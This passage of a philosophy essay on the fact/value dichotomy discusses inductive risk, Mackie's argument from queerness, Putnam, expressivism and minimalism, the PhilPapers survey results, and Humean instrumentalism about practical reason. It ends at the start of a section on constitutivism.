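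Attempts to explain epistemic reasons without anything normative have so far worked better for beliefs about wet streets than for theories of gravity. This is good evidence against the blanket claim that reason never applies to values, but it doesn't show that any particular final goal is irrational. People who disagree about gravity at least agree that they are trying to describe the world correctly, but people who disagree about what to live for may share no aim.

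### The cost of being wrong

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner gave a separate argument that scientists need values. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but the evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

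We can make this precise with decision theory. Let *p* be the probability that the hypothesis is true, *a* the loss from accepting it if it is false, and *r* the loss from rejecting it if it is true. Suppose the scientist must either accept or reject it, and that a correct choice brings no loss.

- If she accepts the hypothesis, she is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so her expected cost is (1 − *p*)*a*.
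- If she rejects it, she is wrong with probability *p*, so her expected cost is *pr*.

Accepting is better when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pr*. Adding *pa* to both sides gives *a* < *p*(*a* + *r*), so she should accept the hypothesis when

*p* > *a*/(*a* + *r*).

For the belt buckles, the two mistakes might be equally bad. Then *a* = 1 and *r* = 1, and the threshold is 1/2, or 0.5. If wrongly declaring the drug safe is nineteen times as bad as wrongly declaring it dangerous, then *a* = 19 and *r* = 1, and the threshold is 19/20, or 0.95. So a scientist who is 90% sure of each hypothesis should accept that the buckles are fine but not that the drug is safe. (This 0.95 is different from the 5% significance level that scientists often use, which limits how often a test will reject a hypothesis that is true.)

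Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. He used the example of a polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to vaccinate a child needs to be surer that the vaccine is safe than a vet deciding whether to vaccinate a monkey. A scientist who accepts that the vaccine is safe can't serve them both, but if she gives them a probability, each can apply their own threshold.

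Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.9 has to accept the hypothesis that the probability *is* 0.9, and she could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey's defenders can say that being 90% confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's own confidence. But a scientist who publishes the figure still has to decide when she has checked it enough.

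Heather Douglas made a more practical objection in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She pointed out that scientists have to make risky choices long before they reach a final probability. One of her examples was research on whether dioxin, an industrial pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Different pathologists looked at the same slides of rat liver and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who calls the borderline cases cancerous risks making dioxin look more dangerous than it is, while one who calls them harmless risks making it look safer than it is. Either choice affects the probability she reports.

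Jeffrey could say that the scientist should also report a probability for each slide. An ideal reasoner might do this for every slide, instrument and background assumption, but no actual scientist could. So Jeffrey's reply shows only that scientists can leave some decisions to other people.

In Douglas's view, the harm that dioxin might do can affect how much evidence we should demand before we call it safe, but scientists still may not believe whatever is convenient. A company's wish for dioxin to be safe, for example, is not evidence that it is.

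The values Putnam discusses, simplicity and plausibility, help determine how probable a theory is. Rudner is concerned with how serious an error would be, which helps determine how probable the theory must be before a scientist accepts it. Jeffrey's reply to Rudner doesn't affect Putnam's argument, because a scientist who only reports probabilities still has to judge which theories are plausible.

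But Rudner's argument does less than Putnam's to show that values can be objective. We can use the formula to decide whether to approve the drug if we assume that wrongly approving it is nineteen times as bad, but we can't use it to decide whether nineteen is the right number. Robbins could have accepted all of this, let the government decide how bad each error would be, and asked the scientist to work out the threshold.

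### Goals and the division of experience

Goals may also influence how people divide up their experience before they form any theories. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) criticise a common way of modelling how people and animals learn. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to get more reward, usually gives the agent a set of states, which describes the situations it can be in, and a separate reward function, which assigns values to those situations. Amir and colleagues trace this separation back to the fact/value dichotomy and propose that a goal produces both the states and the reward function.

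The idea comes from Dharmakīrti, an Indian Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century. He held that we group different objects under one concept because they serve the same purpose. For example, someone who wants a drink counts several quite different things as cups.

In their model, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Distributions that the goal ranks as equally good belong to the same "telic state". For example, if you only want to get to the park, every route there can count as the same. If you also want a coffee on the way, you need to distinguish the routes that pass a café from those that don't.

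This is plausible as psychology. Someone crossing a busy road watches the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi looks for free cars. But it doesn't follow that goals help to justify beliefs. Wanting coffee gives you a reason to ask which routes pass the café, but it doesn't affect which routes do. Believing that the café is on Mill Lane because you want it to be there is a mistake, even if the model is right.

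The model also keeps more of the old separation between fact and value than its philosophical introduction suggests. It has to specify the possible sequences of actions and observations before a goal can rank them. Amir and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the agent has a fixed model of how its environment behaves. The goal therefore determines how the routes are grouped, but not what the agent expects to see along each one. The model also takes the goal itself as given. It can explain why a thirsty rat and a hungry rat divide up the same maze differently, but it gives no basis for judging that either rat wants the wrong thing.

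## Whether value judgements can be objectively true

The metaphysical arguments for the fact/value dichotomy don't depend on the positivists' idea of a fact. J. L. Mackie thought that objective values would be too strange to exist. Bernard Williams thought that ethical judgements can be true, but only relative to a particular society.

### Mackie's argument from queerness

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), Mackie argued that there are no objective values, meaning that nothing is good or right independently of human purposes and institutions. He didn't deny that people value things, or that a sharp knife is good for cutting bread. *The Argument from Queerness* explains that he thought objective values would be strange in a way that nothing in a scientific picture of the world is, not even black holes.

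Mackie ran several arguments together. The best known is about motivation:

1. Objective values would exist independently of anyone's attitudes.
2. Anyone who correctly judged that something had objective value would be motivated to pursue it, just by judging this.
3. Nothing that exists independently of our attitudes can motivate people in this way.
4. So there are no objective values.

On the standard interpretation, Mackie was an error theorist, so he thought that people who call an act wrong are describing it but are always mistaken. *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* disputes this interpretation, but Mackie did not conclude that moral judgements merely express attitudes.

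Putnam rejected the claim that value judgements must motivate the people who make them. He quoted the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who pointed out that boredom, apathy and despair can stop people from wanting what they judge to be good. A man in despair may sincerely judge that it would be good to see his daughter, yet have no desire to. Anderson added that people use value judgements to notice when their motives have gone wrong. If the man couldn't make this judgement without wanting to see his daughter, he could never notice that he lacked a desire he ought to have.

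Mackie's defenders could weaken the premise and say that value judgements motivate people only insofar as those people are rational. The man in despair is then no counterexample, if despair makes him less rational. But objective values would then not need the power to attract people by themselves, because the motivation would also depend on the person's rationality. It is much less clear that such values couldn't exist.

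People's mistakes also count against the idea that values themselves motivate people. If a woman wrongly believes that she ought to report her neighbour to the police, she may be just as motivated as she would be if she were right. So her motive comes from her judgement and not from a value. Followers of Hume will object to this reply, because they think that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. If her judgement moves her by itself, they will say it is really a kind of desire. A realist must either reject their view of motivation or hold, as Anderson's examples suggest, that value judgements don't motivate by themselves.

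Mackie's argument is harder to answer if it is about reasons rather than motivation. Objective values would give people reasons whatever they wanted, and it is hard to see what in nature could do that. The man's despair doesn't matter here, since he could have a reason to see his daughter without wanting to. Realists can reply that evidence gives people reasons for belief whatever they want. But *The Argument from Queerness* argues that even if realists are right, the only requirements that apply whatever people want might be consistency and coherence, which would not determine which goals anyone should have.

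Mackie also asked what connects the natural features of an act, such as causing pain just for fun, with its wrongness. No description of the pain entails that the act is wrong, yet it seems that an act exactly like it could not have been innocent. Some realists compare this with the way mental states depend on physical ones. But we can imagine a mind that isn't made of matter, whereas it is hard to imagine an act that is wrong for reasons unconnected with its natural features. This is a serious difficulty for Moore's view that values are a special kind of fact.

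Mackie thought that we would need a special faculty to know about objective values. Putnam answered that we have no sense organ for elation either, but we can often see that someone is elated once we have the concept. In the same way, people who have the concept of kindness can sometimes see that someone is being kind.

### Williams and the absolute conception

Williams was less hostile to ethical truth. He distinguished between what is true from some perspective and what is true of the world whoever is looking at it. His "absolute conception" of the world is a description containing only truths of the second kind. He thought that scientists would converge on it if they inquired indefinitely, and that it would be an improved version of physics. It would include properties like size, shape and motion, but not colours, because creatures with different eyes might have no use for the concept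 "green".

Ethical concepts also belong to a perspective. According to Williams, "Peter is cruel" can be true, but only relative to "some social world or other". So it could be true in Wellington's social world that a man who refuses a duel is dishonourable, without being true in ours.

Putnam objected that Williams's line between what belongs to the absolute conception and what doesn't fails to separate facts from values. "Grass is green" isn't part of the absolute conception, and perhaps "grass" isn't either. Vivian Walsh pointed out that economists can't ignore a drought that ruins grasslands, or a shade of green that customers refuse to buy, even if neither would appear in a completed physics. If these are facts, something can be a fact without being part of the absolute conception.

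Putnam added that physics doesn't explain how words can mean anything or how thoughts can be about anything. Williams admitted that it seems impossible to explain this in absolute terms, but it doesn't follow that people don't really think. If we can accept truths about meaning that have no place in the absolute conception, then we can't reject truths about cruelty just because they have no place in it.

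A defender of Williams could look for this reason in how people come to hold their beliefs. Almost everyone sees grass as green, and learning the scientific explanation doesn't make us doubt that it is. But if we learn that a duellist believes in honour because his father and his regiment did, we may well doubt that honour matters. This is a real difference between colours and some values, but it depends on how people acquired those values, not on which words physicists use. It also varies from case to case, since people learn that cruelty is bad partly by finding out what it is like to suffer it.

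### Objectivity without special objects

Putnam thought that ethics, like mathematics, doesn't need a metaphysical explanation. Philosophers have long tried and failed to explain how mathematical knowledge is possible, but nobody concludes that it is a matter of taste whether there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians can prove that there are without first saying where numbers exist. Similarly, Putnam defended the objectivity of ethics without believing in a "Platonic" realm of ethical properties.

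The comparison with mathematics shows that judgements can be objective even if nobody can explain what makes them true. It doesn't show that ethical judgements are objective, because mathematicians have a method for settling disputes and usually agree on the result. Putnam therefore needed to explain how people can tell good value judgements from bad ones, and he took his answer from Dewey.

Dewey distinguished what people value from what is *valuable*, because valuing a thing does not by itself make it valuable. People have to criticise their valuations, and they do so when they run into a problem. Suppose the nurses on a hospital ward send all visitors home at eight because they value quiet. When several patients become distressed at night, the nurses try letting one relative stay with each of them. The ward is noisier but the patients sleep better, and the nurses conclude that they had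 valued quiet too much.

The nurses judged the result by other values, such as the patients' comfort, which they weren't questioning at the time. Putnam thought all inquiry is like this. Nobody starts with facts and no values, and then has to derive a first "ought". So the nurses can improve their values without breaking Hume's Law.

Putnam admitted that there is no formula for deciding when a value judgement has survived enough criticism. But he thought people had learned some general lessons that apply to any kind of inquiry. They should experiment where they can, treat no conclusion as beyond criticism, and let anyone object, whatever their rank. Some of his students complained that this was "another form of fundamentalism". He replied that people had learned these lessons by seeing other methods fail, such as clinging to beliefs or accepting them on authority.

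The students had a point, because whether a method has failed depends partly on what people want from it. A ruler who only wants his subjects to agree might be very pleased with authority as a method. But he has to rely on his own observations to see that it works, and he would be foolish to let his courtiers tell him only what he wants to hear. So even he has reason to use some of Putnam's methods, though not to let his subjects use them.

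Putnam also denied that there could be ethical truths we could never know. He thought that part of what makes something a good solution to a human problem is that human beings can recognise that it is one, at least in good conditions. In contrast, it might be true that there are no intelligent extraterrestrials even if nobody could ever verify it. Putnam's view explains how we can know about values without a special faculty. The difficulty is that we have to use values to decide which conditions are good.

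### More than agreement within a culture?

The American philosopher Richard Rorty, who also admired Dewey, thought that people should talk about "solidarity" instead of objectivity. Since nobody can step outside their own thoughts to compare them with reality itself, he concluded that our solutions to problems are, at best, good by the standards of our own culture. On this view, the nurses have found out what people like them prefer, and there is no further fact for them to be right about.

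Putnam agreed that nobody can make this comparison, but he denied that Rorty's conclusion follows. He couldn't compare his ideas about the world after his death with that world either, yet he bought life insurance to affect what would happen in it. He couldn't get inside his friends' heads, but he still worried about their troubles. Solidarity itself requires other people who really exist. And if it makes no sense to say that our words match reality as it is in itself, it makes no sense to say that they don't.

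This is a good answer to Rorty's general argument, but it leaves a narrower worry about values. What happens after Putnam's death doesn't depend on his culture's standards, but it is less obvious that what is valuable doesn't depend on them. Here Putnam has to rely on Dewey's test. Some people in duelling societies thought duelling was barbaric, so criticism can go against what most people in a culture accept. But if two cultures had each answered every objection anyone could think of and still disagreed, it is hard to see how the test could show either was mistaken.

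The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas took a position between Putnam's and Rorty's. He held that some norms are valid for everyone, especially the norms of honest discussion, but that values vary between ways of life and none is better than another except by a particular group's standards. He once asked Putnam for an example of a value that was more than a preference. Putnam answered that, other things being equal, a world with several morally permissible ideas of how to live well is better than one with only one such idea.

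Putnam also argued that norms can't be objective unless some values are. In *The Fact/Value Dichotomy*, Chakraborty (2018) discusses Putnam's example of the norm "avoid unchaste behaviour", which makes no sense to people who lack the concept of chastity. If there is no truth about what is unchaste, it is unclear what people discussing the norm are talking about. This argument works for norms that use thick concepts, but Habermas could reply that "don't lie to people you are reasoning with" doesn't obviously use one.

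### Values as ordinary facts

Other realists answer Mackie by arguing that values are natural facts. In "Moral Realism" (1986), the American philosopher Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for milk because it reminds him of home. Lonnie is dehydrated, so milk would make him feel worse and clear fluids would help. Railton held that what is good for Lonnie is, roughly, what he would want his actual self to want if he knew all about his condition. This is a fact about Lonnie that a doctor could discover. Railton gave a related account of what is morally right, in which everyone's interests count equally.

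If wrongness is a natural property, in the way that water is H2O, there is no mystery about how it depends on natural facts. But the American philosopher Gilbert Harman asked why we should think that moral facts explain anything. Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, illustrates Harman's question with two observers. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and believes that a proton has gone by, and we need a proton to explain what she saw. Jane sees Albert set fire to a cat for fun and believes that he has done something wrong. To explain her belief, it seems enough to mention what Albert did and how Jane feels about cruelty.

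Nicholas Sturgeon replied that Harman had assumed the physicist's theory was roughly true but had not assumed the same about Jane's moral views. If Jane's views are roughly true, Albert would have had to do something different, such as washing the cat, for his act not to have been wrong. Jane would have seen this and not thought he was doing wrong, so her belief does depend on whether the act was wrong.

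Sturgeon's reply shows that Harman can't dismiss moral facts so quickly, but it isn't evidence for Jane's views. Someone who thinks washing cats is wrong could make the same argument. If that person's views are true, their belief that Albert is doing wrong when he washes the cat also depends on whether he is doing wrong.

Sturgeon and some other naturalists, often called Cornell realists, think that moral properties consist of natural ones but aren't identical to any property we could pick out in non-moral terms. They compare moral properties with pain, which may take different physical forms in different creatures. They also offer moral explanations, for example that racial oppression caused protests in apartheid South Africa. Cline objects that the most convincing of these explanations use thick words like "oppression". If Väyrynen is right that such words are not evaluative in meaning,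 the explanations don't show that evaluative properties cause anything. Cornell realists would then have to rely on less convincing examples, such as that a man failed to organise a search for missing people because he was "no damn good".

Naturalism also leaves a question about goals. If Talia knew everything relevant and still wanted to count blades of grass, Railton's account would give us no grounds to say that counting was bad for her. His account of what is right doesn't depend on her wants in this way, but she might know that an act is right in his sense and not care. Whether her indifference would be irrational is a further question, as it is with the madman who wants a nuclear war.

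### Expressivism and minimal truth

Expressivists, the modern noncognitivists, start from attitudes instead of facts. Simon Blackburn holds that to judge that racism is wrong is to disapprove of it, and Allan Gibbard explains moral judgements in terms of planning how to act. Expressivists can explain why moral judgements motivate people without appealing to a strange property. They can also explain why we can't judge one act wrong and an exactly similar act innocent. A person who did so would have no stable attitude to guide them the next time.

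The obvious objection is that people say "it's true that racism is wrong", and attitudes aren't true or false. Expressivists reply by adopting minimal accounts of truth and related ideas. Akhlaghi (2023), in *The Problems of Creeping Minimalism*, sets out four of them, which are roughly as follows:

- "P" is true if and only if P.
- "P" expresses a belief if and only if "P" can be true or false.
- A thing has a property if and only if it is true to say that it does.
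- A sentence represents a thing as being a certain way if and only if the sentence is true just when the thing is that way.

Blackburn disapproves of racism, so he says that racism is wrong. He can then say that it is *true* that racism is wrong, which expresses the same disapproval. He can add that racism has the property of being wrong. He can even say racism would be wrong if everybody approved of it, because he also disapproves of racism in that imaginary society. Minimalists think there is nothing more to truth, belief, properties and representation than is involved in saying such things.

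Putnam dismissed minimalism about truth for implying that ethical claims "are not 'really' true". He dismissed it too quickly, because minimalists think there is no deeper kind of truth that ethical claims could lack.

But if expressivists can say everything that realists say, it is hard to see what they disagree about. In 2004 the philosopher James Dreier called this the problem of creeping minimalism. Minimalism also makes the dichotomy hard to state. If "it's true that racism is wrong" means no more than "racism is wrong", anyone who thinks racism is wrong has to reject the claim that only factual judgements can be true. Saying that values aren't facts doesn't help, because a minimalist can treat "it's a fact that racism is wrong" in the same way.

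One proposal is to distinguish minimal truth from a more substantial kind, such as correspondence to reality, and to say that realists believe moral judgements are true in the substantial sense. Akhlaghi points out that many expressivists can't accept this, since they don't think the substantial kind makes sense. He concludes that no way of drawing the distinction will satisfy both sides.

Dreier suggested distinguishing realists from expressivists by how they explain what it is to have a moral belief. According to Golub's summary in *metasemantic expressivism and the question of realism part 2*, realists mention moral facts and properties, while expressivists mention only desire-like attitudes. For example, a realist explains Jane's belief that Albert's act is wrong by saying that her thought is about wrongness, while Blackburn explains it by saying that she disapproves of the act. Simpson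 (2017) amends the test in *Solving the problem of creeping minimalism*. It does seem to need some repair, because error theorists are not expressivists but don't think there are any moral facts to mention.

Still, Dreier seems to have found a real difference, and both sides can understand it without agreeing about the nature of truth. On his approach, the dichotomy becomes the claim that we have to mention facts to explain beliefs about hedgehogs but only attitudes to explain beliefs about value. This is much weaker than the claim that reason can't support values, so Blackburn can accept it and still give reasons against racism.

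But minimal truth doesn't help anyone criticise a goal. We can say it is true that counting grass is a waste of time, but Talia can just as easily say it is true that counting grass is worthwhile, so we would still have to give her a reason.

### What philosophers believe

The PhilPapers Survey is the largest recent record of philosophers' opinions on these questions. It ran from 15 October to 16 November 2020, and 1,785 of the 7,685 philosophers invited (23%) completed it (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). The percentages below, from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, count people who accepted a view or leaned towards it, and exclude anyone who skipped the question or didn't know enough about it. Respondents could choose more than one answer or give a different one.

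| Question | Answers | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Are there moral facts? | Moral realism 62.1%, anti-realism 26.1% | 1,719 |
| What are moral judgements? | Cognitivism 69.3%, noncognitivism 20.7% | 1,636 |
| Do moral judgements motivate by themselves? | Yes (internalism) 41.0%, no (externalism) 39.3% | 1,429 |
| Which theory of morality is right? | Naturalist realism 31.6%, non-naturalism 26.6%, constructivism 20.8%, expressivism 10.6%, error theory 5.3% | 1,024 |

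Constructivists, who appear in the last row, think that moral truths depend on what people would accept from some suitable standpoint.

Most of these philosophers therefore think value judgements can be true, but they are almost evenly divided over Mackie's premise about motivation. In departments comparable to those in a similar 2009 survey, externalism had gained support and become the more popular view.

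The sample is not representative of philosophers everywhere. Outside six English-speaking countries, Bourget and Chalmers invited only people who publish in English, and about 80% of respondents described themselves as analytic philosophers. They also warn that the people who chose to answer may differ from those who didn't, and they don't claim that philosophers' opinions are a guide to the truth. The answers about realism are also hard to interpret, because an expressivist who accepts minimal truth thinks there are moral facts and so might have chosen either answer.

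## Whether reason governs only the choice of means

Hume held that reasoning never bears on a final goal, because a goal is not the kind of thing that reason can assess. His argument is about what desires and emotions are, so it doesn't depend on whether value judgements can be true. Someone could therefore hold his position even if there are truths about value and we know some of them.

### Hume's argument about passions

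Hume claimed that reason can assess only what is true or false, and that only something that represents the world can be true or false. He thought that a passion, his word for both desires and emotions, represents nothing, so it can't agree or conflict with reason.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that passions represent nothing. Hume called a passion an "original existence", meaning that it isn't a copy of anything else. He wrote that his anger no more referred to another object than did his being thirsty, sick, or more than five feet tall. My belief that a bridge is open is wrong if the bridge is closed, but my desire to cross it doesn't have to match anything.

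Hume held that a passion can't itself be unreasonable. He allowed two exceptions, when a passion rests on a false belief and when we choose the wrong means to satisfy it, but in both cases he blamed only the belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a driver who intends to get to Memphis and stays on 95 North because he falsely believes that it goes there. On Hume's view, the driver's belief is unreasonable but his intention is not.

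Resentment is harder for Hume to explain. Suppose Clare resents her brother because she thinks he missed her wedding to go fishing, and then she learns that he was in hospital. If her resentment disappears, Hume's account covers the case. But suppose she accepts that he did nothing wrong and still resents him for not coming. Her resentment no longer rests on a false belief, yet it is unwarranted, like a man's terror of a spider that he knows to be harmless. Hume could insist that it is merely unpleasant or unkind, but her friends can point out that she has nothing to resent her brother *for*, and she may see that they are right even if the feeling persists.

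Wallace and Kiesewetter say that there are reasons for emotions, even though people don't usually form or change their emotions by deliberating. Resentment, like fear, has a standard other than truth, so an attitude can be open to reason even if it isn't true or false.

It doesn't follow that final goals have a standard of this kind. Presumably a goal would be warranted if its object were worth pursuing, and many of Hume's followers doubt that anything is worth pursuing independently of what people want. They may be right, but they need an argument specifically about goals, because Hume's general argument would also imply that Clare's resentment is beyond criticism.

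### Instrumentalism and Hume's own view

In *The Myth of Egoism*, the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1999) describes instrumentalism as the view that practical reason has only one principle, which is to take the means to our ends. An instrumentalist therefore thinks that people can be irrational in failing to take the means to their ends, but not in having those ends.

Hume may not have held this view, though philosophers often call it Humean. He thought that, strictly speaking, only beliefs are unreasonable. An example from the philosopher John Broome shows how odd this is. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He is clearly irrational, yet he has no false beliefs. The driver on the way to Memphis, by contrast, has a false belief about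 the road, but he is not irrational if he had good evidence for it.

Many philosophers therefore read Hume as a sceptic about all practical reason, who thought that neither ends nor the choice of means could be irrational. Others reject this reading. Nicholas Sturgeon, quoted in Stephen Finlay's *Against All Reason?*, respected Hume too much to believe he took such a strict view seriously. Finlay knows of no passage in which Hume explicitly says that it is reasonable to neglect the means to one's ends. But he thinks this follows from Hume's claim that actions can't be contrary to reason, and I see no way to avoid that inference if Hume meant the claim literally.

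Instrumentalism also differs from egoism, although people often hold the two together, especially in economics. An egoist thinks that each of us ought to maximise the satisfaction of our own desires. Korsgaard points out that this doesn't follow from a principle that only requires us to take the means to whatever ends we have. If an addict cares more about heroin tonight than about his health next year, the principle gives him no reason to put his health first. An egoist might reply that the addict doesn't *really* want the heroin, just as someone who mistakes vinegar for vodka doesn't really want to drink the vinegar. But the addict knows what he is taking. Korsgaard suspects that people deny he really wants it because they already think it is irrational to want it, which is a judgement about his ends.

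Instrumentalists can allow that there are other kinds of incoherence. It seems incoherent to intend to do two things that you believe you can't do together, or to refuse to intend what you believe you ought to do. A person's preferences may also be inconsistent with one another. But none of these is a fault in a single goal considered by itself.

The PhilPapers Survey also asked about practical reason. Bourget and Chalmers report that 38.7% of those who answered accepted or leaned towards an Aristotelian view, 30.6% a Humean one and 18.9% a Kantian one, while 16.1% gave another answer. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Roughly, Aristotelians think that reasoning well includes understanding what a good human life is like, and Kantians think that some requirements of reason apply to everyone, regardless of what they want. We can't tell how many of the Humeans are instrumentalists,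 since a sceptic about practical reason might choose the same label.

### The means-end norm

If the man on the windowsill is irrational, there should be some norm that he violates. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers largely agree that something has gone wrong when, at a single time, a person

- intends an end,
- believes that they will achieve it only if they now intend a certain means, and
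- does not intend that means.

Reason requires a person to intend a means only under certain conditions. She has to *intend* the end, so someone who merely wants a BMW needn't intend to do the kind of job that would pay for one. The means has to be necessary, so a woman who intends to go to Alaska needn't intend to fly if she could go by sea. *Intending* the means must also be necessary. A dentist may believe that she can't remove a tooth without causing pain, but she needn't intend the pain, since it will happen whether or not she intends it. She does need to intend to use her instruments. Finally, the intention has to be necessary now. A new doctoral student needn't yet intend to submit the final paperwork if she trusts that she will intend to when the time comes.

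There is more than one way to escape this kind of incoherence. Finlay imagines a man who intends to give his wife a sapphire ring for their anniversary, but can only get one by stealing it. If having the end meant that he was required to intend the means, rationality would require him to intend a theft. But he could also give up on the ring and buy her something else. Many philosophers therefore apply the requirement to the whole combination:

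Rationality requires that, if you intend an end and believe that a means is necessary for it, you intend the means.

The man can satisfy this requirement by intending to steal the ring or by no longer intending to give her one. He could also stop believing that theft is the only way, though he would need evidence for that. Philosophers call the requirement "wide-scope" because "requires" applies to the whole "if" sentence, not just to the part about the means.

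We can't use this norm to criticise a goal by itself. Suppose a woman intends to kill her boss and believes that she has to poison the office coffee to do it, but doesn't intend to poison it. She could become coherent either by giving up the murder or by deciding to poison the coffee. If we think giving up the murder is the more rational choice, we must be relying on something other than the means-end norm.

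It is also unclear why she should care about being coherent. Joseph Raz thinks incoherence shows that a person's rational capacities aren't working well, but that it doesn't follow that she has a reason to be coherent every time. Niko Kolodny thinks that when we point out someone's incoherence, we are reminding her of what she already believes she has reason to do. Michael Bratman argues that we do have a reason to be coherent, because we have a reason to govern our own lives and we fail to do this when we are incoherent. But an instrumentalist can't accept this answer as it stands, because Bratman thinks we have a reason to govern ourselves whether or not doing so helps us get something else we want.

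James Dreier argued that the means-end norm has a special status because nobody could respond to reasons without it. He drew on a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets him to accept another premise, that if the first premises are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise still won't draw the conclusion, and adding more premises doesn't help. Similarly, if someone refuses to take the means to her ends, we can't help by giving her the further end of being instrumentally rational, because she won't take the means to that either.

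Dreier concluded that only instrumental reasons are ultimate. But even if we must be able to take means to ends before we can act on any reason, we can't infer from this what reasons we have. Similarly, geometry is about shapes even though we must be able to draw inferences to follow its proofs.

### Can the instrumental principle stand alone?

Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argued that we can't be rationally required to take the means to our ends unless we are also rationally required to have certain ends. If she is right, instrumentalism is incoherent, because it accepts the requirement about means but rejects all requirements about ends.

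Her argument assumes that a principle can't guide people unless they can violate it. Donald Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates this with the king in *The Little Prince*, who only commands what is going to happen anyway. When the prince asks him to order a sunset, the king consults an almanac and promises to command one at about twenty to eight that evening. Nobody disobeys him, but he has no real authority.

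Korsgaard thought that instrumentalists risk making their principle just as empty. If a person's end is whatever he wants most, and what he wants most is whatever he pursues, then he can't fail to pursue his end. So the instrumentalist has to distinguish a person's ends from what he pursues, and Korsgaard considered two ways to do this. One is to say that his ends are what he has reason to want, but then reason does assess ends. The other is to say that his ends are what he "really wants", even when he is tempted by something else. The instrumentalist then has to claim that the person *ought* to pursue what he really wants, which Korsgaard thought goes beyond a principle about means.

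Hubin replies that people's ends are easy to distinguish from what they pursue. Amelia, for example, most wants a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother. She tries to keep the peace because she thinks this will make her mother less overbearing. But it will never work, and only standing up for herself would help. She may not be irrational, since she may have no way of knowing this. Still, her own end counts against what she is doing, so instrumentalists can give her advice that she isn't already following.

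Hubin adds that instrumentalists can advise someone to give up a final end. Suppose Amelia can't improve the relationship without sacrificing everything else she cares about, but will keep trying as long as she values it for its own sake. She then has an instrumental reason to stop valuing it, if she can. This still criticizes the end only for its effect on the other things she cares about.

Korsgaard could reply that "Amelia ought to do what serves her ends" still isn't a principle about means. Hubin agrees. On his view, instrumentalism combines two claims. The first, which almost everyone accepts, is that a reason to pursue an end is also a reason to take the means to it. The second is that all reasons ultimately come from what a person wants or values. He thinks Korsgaard's real worry is that an end can't give someone a reason to take the means to it unless there is a reason to have that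 end.

Warren Quinn had a similar worry. He imagined someone disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, and couldn't see how this disposition gave the person any reason to turn on radios. Hubin agrees that it doesn't, but thinks that valuing something involves more than being disposed to do it. Some people, for example, are disposed to fall asleep in department meetings but don't value doing so. This distinction answers Quinn's example, but we can still ask why valuing something should give a person a reason to pursue it.

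Hubin answers that this is simply what he means by a reason. He compares reasons with laws. In the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's theory, a statute is legally valid if it meets the tests set by the legal system's most basic rule, but that rule is itself neither valid nor invalid. It is just a fact that people accept it. Hart thought asking whether the basic rule is valid is like asking whether the standard metre bar in Paris is the correct length. Similarly, Hubin thinks an action is "rationally advisable" if it is suitably related to what a person ultimately values, while those values are neither advisable nor inadvisable.

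This is a good answer to the charge that instrumentalism is incoherent, but it makes instrumentalism a more modest view. We can say what the law requires in a country with terrible laws without thinking that anyone should obey them. In the same way, Hubin says he would urge people with Nazi values to act *against* the reasons those values give them. He allows us to evaluate actions from perspectives other than the agent's, as long as we don't say we are evaluating what is rationally advisable. So someone who argues that the Nazis ought to give up their goals may disagree with Hubin only about how to use the word "rational".

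### Can anyone violate the norm?

Finlay defends the Humean side differently, by denying that there is an instrumental norm of reason. He thinks such a norm would have to be one that people can violate but nobody can sensibly question. Some versions fail because they make unreasonable demands. If a man values world peace but believes the only way to achieve it is to slaughter half the world's population, they would require him to either pursue the slaughter or stop valuing peace. Finlay thinks the version about intentions is reasonable but impossible to violate.

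Finlay gives the example of someone who wants to spot a kitten in the dark so as not to step on it, and who believes he can do this only by turning on the light. As long as he intends to spot the kitten, he is set on doing whatever he thinks is necessary to spot it, so he intends to turn on the light. He doesn't intend to startle the fish, even if he knows the light will startle them, because startling them doesn't help him see the kitten. Finlay concludes that if this person doesn't intend to turn on the light, he can't really intend to spot the kitten.

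This seems to conflict with everyday examples of weakness, such as a smoker who resolves to quit and then lights a cigarette. Finlay replies that the smoker can have one more cigarette today and still quit tomorrow. If he resolved never to smoke again, he gives up that resolution when he lights the cigarette, though he may still wish he could keep it. Or he may deceive himself about what he resolved.

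Korsgaard thinks instead that the addict's will fails first, and that he then hides the failure from himself by telling himself that it won't hurt just this once. She compares him to people who find it hard to admit that they dozed off for a moment.

Both descriptions probably fit some people, but Finlay needs his to fit everyone. A woman might intend to go abroad next week and know she has to renew her passport this afternoon. She hasn't cancelled her hotel, and she would tell anyone who asked that she is going, but she stays on the sofa until the passport office closes. It seems natural to say she still intended to go. Finlay could answer that she must have stopped intending to go, or lost sight of the deadline. But if he treats every failure to take the means as proof that the person has given up the end or misunderstood the means, no example could count against his view.

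Finlay would keep the word "ought". He thinks that "you ought to take the train" recommends the train from the point of view of some end, such as getting to work on time. Like Hubin, he therefore accepts "oughts" that are relative to a person's ends and doesn't look for a further "ought" behind them, whereas Korsgaard needs to show that there is one.

### Constitutivism

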